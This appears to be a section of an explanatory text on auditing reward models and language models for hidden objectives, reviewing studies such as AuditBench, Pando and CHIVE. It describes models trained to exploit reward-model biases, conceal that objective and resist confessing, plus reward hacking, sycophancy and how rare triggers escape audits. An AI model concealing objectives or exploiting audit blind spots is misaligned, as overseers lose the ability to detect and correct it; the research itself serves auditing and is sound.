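The example is simplified, but real reward models have related biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions they could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations reduced biases about length and hedging, but whenever it reduced agreement with wrong answers, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of responses that differed in one feature and found that reward models'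 preferences differed substantially from human preferences on sycophancy, and even more on vagueness and jargon.

A constant weight on flattery is less realistic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences, the kind of data used to train reward models. It found that people's preference for agreement varied with the dataset and topic, and was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A reward model could therefore favour flattery in only a few kinds of conversation, which would make the behaviour harder to detect in an average across conversations.

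### How little a rare behaviour can lower the score

The surrogate's 88% at least leaves something to investigate. A behaviour that rarely occurs leaves almost nothing. Suppose a trigger changes the predictor's output on a share $q$ of inputs. Let $f$ be the predictor with this behaviour, $f_0$ the same predictor without it, and $s$ the concept-based version. Since $f$ and $f_0$ differ on at most a share $q$ of inputs,

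$$\Pr(s = f) \ge \Pr(s = f_0) - q$$

For a behaviour triggered on 1 input in 1,000, agreement can fall by at most 0.001, even if the concept-based version is wrong on every triggered input.

The same limit applies to the accuracy of the concept-based version. If the predictor is 90% accurate and chance is 50%, the normalised completeness score can fall by at most

$$\frac{0.001}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.0025$$

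A score of 0.9500 would fall to 0.9475 at worst, a change that sampling error easily hides. With 1,000 test inputs and 95% agreement, the standard error of the agreement is 0.007, seven times the largest effect the behaviour could have on agreement.

A random sample of 1,000 inputs also has a 37% chance of containing no triggered input. The auditor needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. At 95% agreement, that sample would contain roughly 150 ordinary disagreements and three caused by the trigger.

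The bound holds for measures that count each input once, but a measure that squares each error can be more sensitive. If a trigger unrelated to the named concepts raised a reward by 10 standard deviations on 1 input in 1,000, it would add about 0.1 to the mean squared error. An auditor with access to continuous outputs should therefore report the largest errors along with the average.

Collecting more ordinary inputs also won't help if the trigger never occurs among them. The score may not fall if a named concept can stand in for the hidden objective, as happened with service and waiting time.

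### A place to look, but no name

A residual gives the auditor somewhere to start. In the flattery example, it is

$$0.5 \times (\text{flattery} - 0.6 \times \text{politeness})$$

and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The auditor can sort the responses by its value and read those at the top, which will be more flattering than their politeness would suggest. Sorting also helps with rare behaviours. A triggered input that barely affects the average could be the first one on the sorted list, provided that the sample contains it.

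Someone still has to work out what those responses have in common. They might all flatter the user, but they might also agree with the user's opinions, sound enthusiastic or contain a lot of exclamation marks. Someone has to test each possible name with edits. An auditor searching Steerling-8B's many unnamed concepts would face the same naming problem with each one.

A small residual isn't an all-clear either, since politeness could be standing in for flattery.

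### Searching without a list

Another approach is to have a language model suggest the names. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did this for Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a public leaderboard:

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the reward.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
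3. The method keeps features that the reward model favours and a stronger language model, acting as judge, dislikes.
4. A language model proposes variations on the best candidates, and the cycle repeats.

One finding was that the reward model often preferred responses with extra spaces between words. Few people would have put that on a list of concepts. The search reached it by luck, because one sampled response contained a typo. The first candidate was spelling mistakes, then repeated words, extra spacing and finally triple spaces.

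Even an open-ended search can misdescribe a bias. One candidate bias was a preference for short quotations attributed to an official in answers about made-up events. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested a broader description, they found that the reward model favoured invented details in general. They warn that a description may be a special case of the true bias or merely correlate with it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) filters candidate explanations with counterfactual tests and used the results to identify six likely ways of exploiting reward models. Training on data built around these exploits made three reward models more robust.

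Language models with hidden objectives are a harder target. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful techniques included inspecting which sparse-autoencoder features became active.

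An auditor can find the behaviours an objective produces without finding the objective itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this with a replica of that model in *Introspection Adapters*. They used hundreds of other models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the objective that connected them, which was to raise its reward-model score. An auditor with all 52 biases on a list could also miss that objective.

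### AuditBench: finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in AuditBench by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using four methods for each behaviour. They trained the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used either a milder or a stronger method to train them not to confess. One model always flatters the user, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and a third inserts messages about AI welfare only when the task appears to be writing synthetic data.

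The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of a response, with help | 51.6% |
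| The same three techniques, without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"With help" means that another model generated many varied prompts for the technique instead of the auditor. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. On models given the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools.

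Flattery was among the easiest behaviours to find, because it appears in ordinary responses. A bias towards flattery may be much harder to notice in a reward model than in a chatbot that flatters everyone.

Some tools produced good evidence by themselves but didn't help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- The auditor often didn't use the tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.
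- Noisy tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.
- It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features about competitive programming, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In another case, the auditor had summaries that plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor called this sycophancy and missed the behaviour. This is much like misattribution in a surrogate, except that the familiar concept came from the auditor's expectations instead of a written list.

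Better tools have since raised some of these figures. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method in their own comparison, though Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with a new version of honesty steering, up from 35% to 39% with the original. The poor result in the table was therefore a problem with that version of the tool, although the new test covered only the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit.

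### When the vocabulary is complete

Auditing can be difficult even when no concept is missing from the vocabulary. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each input has ten labelled fields and the rule depends on one to four of them, so a list of the fields is a complete vocabulary.

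Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a false explanation that cites irrelevant fields. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
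|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the decision. It was the most useful tool when the model's explanation was absent or false. Other gradient scores helped somewhat less, and the remaining tools did not reliably help.

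Zhong and colleagues then examined what determined the tools' scores. Gradient scores depended largely on whether a field was part of the rule. Scores from the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. As with the probe for ambition, detecting a listed concept isn't evidence that the model relies on it.

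### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and asks a strong language model to pick out anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and a judge checks the experiments.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. A concept vocabulary is unlikely to include "misled by parameter names", but the agent found this problem in an investigation that cost a dollar or two.

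Karvonen and colleagues used these cases to test three tools that read activations. A language model was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for both of the models being explained and for predictor models from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, stated that the concept caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

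The test excluded tools that intervene on the model, because the tools had to predict the result of an experiment and intervening would be nearly the same as running it. The test also covered only behaviours that a clean edit can change, so it might miss a diffuse objective behind many behaviours.

Another weakness of open-ended auditing is that its results depend on the information the auditor is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri different background material before it tested coding agents. In every condition, Petri also had a description of the behaviour to look for. A panel of models scored how strongly the agents showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, across about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, agent and material.

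Providing a real codebase lowered the score for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores in the other two pairings were already near the minimum. Providing transcripts of the same agent on a related benchmark raised scores in all four pairings, in one from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that the auditor benefited mainly from knowing more about what behavior to provoke.

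The transcripts made no difference with another description of the same behaviour, and neither kind of material consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. But the agents were the same in every condition, so a low score from one configuration of an automated auditor is weak evidence that a behaviour is rare. A fixed vocabulary has the advantage that an auditor can apply the same edits to every version of a model and compare the results.

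### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Most of the evidence about finding hidden objectives comes from models that researchers trained to have them, but an objective that emerges during ordinary training may look quite different inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training often leaves traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, so it looks normal there.

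In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used up to seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, and matched the versions so that each showed its quirk about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirks much more easily in some versions than in others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise, and harder still when the model had learned them from another model's responses.

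But planted behaviours aren't always easier to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training had damaged many of these models. The Pando models they examined had 86% of the original model's chat quality, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among Szablewski and colleagues' models, it also worked better on those with stronger general abilities.

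This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues make for their results. They reason that if tools struggle on simple planted rules, real audits must be at least as hard, but some of the difficulty may come from the damage. AuditBench's success rates could likewise overestimate or underestimate success on natural objectives, and nobody yet knows which.

The objection concerns how well open-ended tools work. It doesn't strengthen the case for a fixed vocabulary, which has no term for an unlisted objective, whether that objective was planted or arose naturally.

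### What an audit report can claim

With a fixed vocabulary, an auditor of the reward model could properly report the following:

- **Measured reliance.** "Making responses more polite changed the reward by less than 0.05 on average, in 500 edited pairs." This needs edits, and someone has to check that they didn't add flattery. A surrogate's weight of 0.3 supports only the statement that politeness helps to predict the reward.
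- **Coverage.** "The three concepts explain 88% of the variance in the reward on these responses." The report should say where the responses came from, and give the largest errors as well as the average.
- **Scope.** "We tested for reliance on accuracy, politeness and detail." The phrase "no hidden objectives found" would suggest a search that nobody carried out.

An open-ended search beforehand would widen the scope. If the search found flattery, the auditor could add it to the vocabulary, confirm it with edits and test for it in every later version of the reward model.

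The auditor can also calculate how common a problem could be without being found in a search of the residual, the part of each reward that the concepts leave unexplained. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen responses and their residuals, and find nothing worrying. They can then say with 95% confidence that any behaviour they would have recognised as worrying affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 responses of the kind sampled. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of input, or to a bias towards flattery that every reviewer mistook for politeness.
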